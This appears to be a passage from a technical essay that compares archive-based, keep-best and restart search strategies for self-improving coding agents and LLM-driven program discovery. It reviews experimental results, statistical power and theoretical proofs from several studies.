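With $40,000, the keep-best arm can make four climbs. At least one almost always reaches 50%, but none goes higher. Every row is a fair comparison, so reporting only one gives an incomplete answer. The example assumes the researcher can tell which climb ended highest. If the scores are noisy, that takes extra tests, and their cost should come out of the same budget.

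The number of runs limits how small a difference the experiment can detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference d at the usual 5% significance level, each arm needs roughly

m = 16 × (s/d)²

runs, where s is the standard deviation of the final scores within an arm. If s is four points, detecting a four-point difference takes 16 runs per arm. A ten-point difference takes about three, although the formula is too optimistic for such small numbers and five would be safer.

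### Comparisons that favor an archive

The *Hyperagents* experiments meet several of these standards. Zhang and colleagues ran each system five times from the same first agent, with 100 rounds per run. They picked each run's best agent by its validation or training score, then tested it on held-out tasks. In each run, the agents had to predict whether a conference had accepted a research paper and write reward functions for the simulated robot described earlier. The table gives medians, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

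| System | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.710 (0.590–0.750) | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) |
| Keep-latest | 0.0 (0.0–0.560) | 0.116 (0.0–0.348) |
| Archive with a fixed improver | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) | 0.213 (0.180–0.348) |

The intervals are wide, but they are more informative than they look. Zhang and colleagues calculated them by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing new samples from the results. If they drew from the five runs, a 95% interval for the median stretches from the worst run to the best. That would mean the full system's worst run beat the keep-latest system's best run on both jobs, by 0.590 to 0.560 on one and 0.355 to 0.348 on the other. Ten runs can be split into two groups of five in 252 ways, so if the two systems were equally good, all five of the full system's runs would have a 1 in 252 chance of beating all five keep-latest runs on a given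 job.

The size of the gap on paper review is harder to interpret. The first agent scored 0.0 because its answers weren't in the required format, not because the model couldn't judge papers. At least three of the five keep-latest runs also ended at 0.0, so they may never have fixed the format. The best keep-latest run did fix it and scored 0.560. A fault in one job could also hide progress in the other, because an agent that failed the first few tests on either job got zero for all its remaining tasks on both.

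This experiment had no keep-best or restart arm, so it can't show whether the archive would have beaten hill climbing. The last row shows that the archive wasn't enough by itself. When the original agent made all the changes, the system kept its archive but made no progress on paper review in most runs.

One robotics experiment, *LEMCA* (Krishna, Pacelli and Jayaraman, 2026), did include a keep-best arm. A language model designed controllers that switch between modes, such as sensing that uses few resources in open space and sensing that uses more near obstacles. The aim was to find the controller that used the fewest resources while meeting a safety target. The system keeps a population of 20 designs. In each generation, it adds three new designs and keeps the best 17 of the old ones. To pick a parent, it draws five designs at random and takes the best.

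Krishna and colleagues compared keeping a population of designs with refining the best design, refining the latest design, and continuing one long conversation with the model. They ran each search three times for up to 20 generations, with two different safety targets. The three simpler searches leveled off at running costs about 50% to 60% higher than the population search's.

The gap is large, but the searches may not have run the same number of tests, because the experimenters measured progress by generation. The population search tests three new designs per generation. If the simpler searches tested only one, they ran 20 tests while the population search ran 60. The population search also showed the model other designs alongside the parent, so some of its advantage may have come from combining ideas rather than from having more parents to choose from.

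Agrawal and colleagues made a more direct comparison for GEPA, the system that improves prompts, by changing only the rule for picking a parent and keeping the budget the same. One rule always picked the prompt with the best average score. Another kept the top four. GEPA's own rule picked only among prompts that no other prompt dominates. The scores come from test questions that the search had not used, in benchmarks for multi-step questions (HotpotQA), precise instructions (IFBench), fact checking (HoVer) and privacy (PUPA).

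| Parent rule | HotpotQA | IFBench | HoVer | PUPA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 42.3 | 36.9 | 35.3 | 80.8 | 48.8 |
| Always the best | 58.3 | 30.4 | 45.3 | 85.5 | 54.9 |
| Top four | 57.3 | 36.4 | 41.0 | 81.1 | 54.0 |
| GEPA's rule | 62.3 | 38.6 | 52.3 | 91.9 | 61.3 |

GEPA's rule produced an average gain of 12.4 points, about double the 6.1 points from the always-best rule. In one search that Agrawal and colleagues illustrate, the always-best rule found a better prompt at once, then used the rest of its budget without improving on it. Restarts might have helped there, but the experiment didn't include them.

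Keeping the four leading prompts was no better than keeping one. Prompts with similar average scores may also have similar strengths, so the other three may have added little variety.

The table has only one score for each rule and benchmark, so it doesn't show how much the results would vary between searches. The HotpotQA and HoVer scores are consistent with a test set of 300 questions. If one prompt is right and the other wrong on a fifth of those questions, the standard error of the difference between their scores is about 2.6 points. GEPA's seven-point lead over the always-best rule on HoVer is then hard to attribute to the choice of questions, while its four-point lead on HotpotQA could be luck. GEPA leads on all four benchmarks, which strengthens the case that its advantage is real.

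Two further comparisons used circle packing, the problem of fitting circles into a limited space as well as possible. *ShinkaEvolve* (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025) tested a rule that, like the Darwin Gödel Machine's, weighs a program's score against its number of children. Hill climbing improved quickly at first and then leveled off, while the weighted rule kept improving and finished ahead. Always changing the original program did worst. The paper shows these results as curves, without a table of final scores.

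*SMCEvolve* (2026) reports a similar test with an equal number of model calls. A rule that started with varied parents and gradually concentrated on the best ones scored 0.9993, compared with 0.9760 for always picking the best and 0.9514 for picking at random. Each score is the best of three runs, so one good run could decide it. Other settings mattered just as much. The top-scoring rule worked with eight programs and made two changes in a row to each. With four programs and four changes, or 16 programs and one change, it scored only 0.9379, well below the always-best rule at its original settings.

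### A much larger comparison finds no general winner

In *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness*, Gupta, Lei and colleagues tested 30 harnesses, which are the sets of rules that run a search. They used four language models, with between 3 billion and 120 billion parameters, and made more than three million model calls. The three test problems were circle packing, a mathematical inequality, and the Heilbronn problem, which asks for points placed so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible.

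Gupta and colleagues' baseline was a keep-best search that generated several changes to the best program in each round and tested them all. Within each of the 12 combinations of model and problem, every harness had the same number of model calls per run, which ranged from 160 to 1,600 across combinations. They ran the baseline 100 times on each problem with the two smaller models and 30 times with the two larger ones. They ran every other harness five times and compared its best result with the best of five baseline runs drawn at random. The large number of baseline runs let them see how often luck alone would produce a strong result.

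Picking parents from a longer list of top programs produced no significant gain in any of the 12 combinations. Occasional random picks looked more promising. The highest-ranked harness used the best program as the parent 80% of the time and otherwise picked one at random from the whole history. In 91% of resampled comparisons, it beat the baseline on most of the 12 combinations.

This harness does need an archive, because any program it has ever tested can become a parent. Its p-value was 0.023, which would look convincing in an experiment with only two arms. But if 30 harnesses were all just as good as the baseline, and their results were independent, the chance that at least one would have a p-value that low is

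1 − 0.977³⁰ ≈ 50%

After Gupta and colleagues corrected for the number of harnesses, the p-value rose to 0.678. The result is compatible with either a modest benefit from the archive or no benefit.

More elaborate archives did worse. Gupta and colleagues started from the baseline and added one part at a time until they had rebuilt OpenEvolve, an open-source system with niches, islands and extra example programs in the prompt. The complete version ranked last, and it beat the baseline on most combinations in only 3% of the resampled comparisons. Scoring a program by all its descendants, much as the Huxley-Gödel Machine does, helped in some cases, especially on the Heilbronn problem, but later additions to these scoring rules sometimes canceled the gains.

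The best rule also depended on the model. On the Heilbronn problem with Qwen3-4B, the best of five keep-best runs averaged 56.1%, while the best of five runs of a randomly chosen harness averaged 43.9%. With Qwen2.5-3B, keep-best scored lower, at 24.5% against 25.4%.

Those five keep-best runs are in effect the restart arm, since the researchers keep only the best result. They averaged 84.4% over all 12 combinations, compared with 82.5% for five runs of one randomly chosen harness. Someone who didn't know which harness suited a problem would therefore have done better on average with restarts than with a randomly chosen harness.

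Switching during the search did better still, averaging 85.8% in a simulation by Gupta and colleagues. The simulation started 12 runs with different harnesses and cut them to five, two and then one as the search progressed, using the same budget as five full runs. The best score halfway through a run predicted the final score well, with a correlation above 0.7 in 11 of the 12 combinations. The best score after a tenth of the run predicted it poorly, with correlations between 0 and 0.47. Runs that led at halfway therefore tended to stay ahead on these problems, which would be less likely if most searches were climbing deceptive slopes.

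Five runs per harness may be too few to detect a moderate gain, and the models are far from the strongest available. The experiment also used a frozen proposer and problems with exact scores, so it couldn't measure how well an archive protects a self-improving agent from damaging edits and record scores that come from luck.

### Proofs that an archive can help

Mathematicians can settle some cases without running a search. *Quality-Diversity Algorithms Can Provably Be Helpful for Optimization* (Qian, Xue and Wang, 2024) compares MAP-Elites, an archive that keeps the best version in each niche, with a population that keeps only the highest scorers. The comparison covers two kinds of problem that no known efficient method can solve exactly. One is choosing the best set of items, up to a limited number, when each extra item tends to add less than the one before. The other is set cover, which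 means choosing sets with the smallest total weight that together include everything on a list.

On both problems, MAP-Elites efficiently finds solutions as close to the best as any efficient method is believed able to guarantee. On some instances, the time the ordinary population needs grows exponentially with the size of the problem.

A set-cover example shows how niches can help. Six towns need phone coverage. One large mast covers all six and costs 10. Small masts cost 1 each and cover one town each, so six of them cover every town for 6. A search starts with the large mast and ranks plans first by coverage and then by cost. Adding a small mast raises the cost, and removing the large one loses all coverage. A keep-best search has to make seven changes at once to reach the cheaper plan. Keeping a population of the 20 best plans doesn't solve this, because it fills up with plans that combine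 the large mast with one or two small ones.

Now suppose an archive has one niche for each number of towns covered. Removing the large mast gives a plan that covers no towns and costs nothing, which fills an empty niche. The search can then add the small masts one by one. The first five each fill a new niche, and the sixth completes a plan that costs 6 and replaces the large mast in the niche for full coverage. The search can therefore reach this plan in seven small steps instead of one large jump.

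The example works because the niches measure progress toward the goal. *Theoretical Analysis of Quality Diversity Algorithms for a Classical Path Planning Problem* (2024) proves that MAP-Elites can efficiently find the shortest routes between all pairs of places. Useful niches are obvious in this problem because each pair of places can have its own, and a shortest route from A to C through B contains a shortest route from A to B. Features of a coding agent that would mark progress in this way are much harder to identify.

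Niches also slow the search on easy problems. *Runtime Analysis of Quality Diversity Algorithms* (2023) includes a problem in which the score counts the correct features, so there are no valleys to cross. With 100 features and a niche for every possible count, a full archive picks the leading version only about 1% of the time, while a hill climber picks it in every round. Like most such theory, these results assume a proposer that makes random changes and scores without noise. They prove that an archive can win by a huge margin on some problems, but not that improving a coding agent is one of them.

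### Conditions that seem to favor an archive

Longer runs appear to help an archive, though the evidence is thin. The *ShinkaEvolve* curves suggest that hill climbing would do better in a short comparison and the weighted rule would do better in a long one. But whether the climb has stalled may matter more than the number of rounds. Zou and colleagues' greedy system was usually still improving when its runs ended, so they designed a system that begins greedily and switches to a broader search after a long stretch without meaningful improvement. None of the experiments above compared all four arms at several run lengths on a self-improving coding agent.

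Interacting changes are the condition with the best theoretical support, since they create the valleys that an archive can cross. Experimental support comes mainly from artificial problems. In *Contrastive Concept-Tree Search for LLM-Assisted Algorithm Discovery*, Leleu, Gunathilaka and colleagues (2026) replaced the language model with a simple editing procedure and gave every idea in a program a hidden value. The ideas formed a tree, and a program could use a specific idea only if it also used the more general ones above it. A program's score was the sum of its ideas' values.

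It was better to concentrate on promising programs when each idea led to many others, and to pick more parents at random when each led to only a few. With real language models, the best balance also varied between problems, though Leleu and colleagues can only conjecture that the structure of the ideas was the reason. None of these experiments varied how strongly changes to a coding agent interact.

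An archive also needs a proposer that can produce several good lineages. Tanveer tested something close to this with LEVI, giving each version of the system the same model, 750 evaluations and three runs. On a problem about running jobs on cheap computers that the provider can take back, several kinds of program were worth developing. LEVI scored 50.2 on it with a richer set of features to define its niches, and 45.2 with a weaker set. On a problem about ordering database transactions, one kind of program dominated, and the two feature sets scored almost the same, 68.3 and 68.0. This fits Li's explanation of why greedy search did well when all the model's proposals led toward one peak.

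Variety at the start made a bigger difference than the choice of niches. When Tanveer removed the step that asks the model for several different first programs, the scores fell to 42.3 on the first problem and 62.8 on the second. An archive can only preserve variety that the proposer has produced. A keep-best system with restarts could also begin each climb from a different program, but the experiment didn't test this.

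A full four-arm test on a self-improving agent, with 16 runs per arm, would be affordable on a cheap benchmark. At the Polyglot prices given earlier, testing the agents in all 64 runs would cost at most $25,600, a little more than one SWE-bench run of the Darwin Gödel Machine. Having the model modify the agents' code would cost extra.
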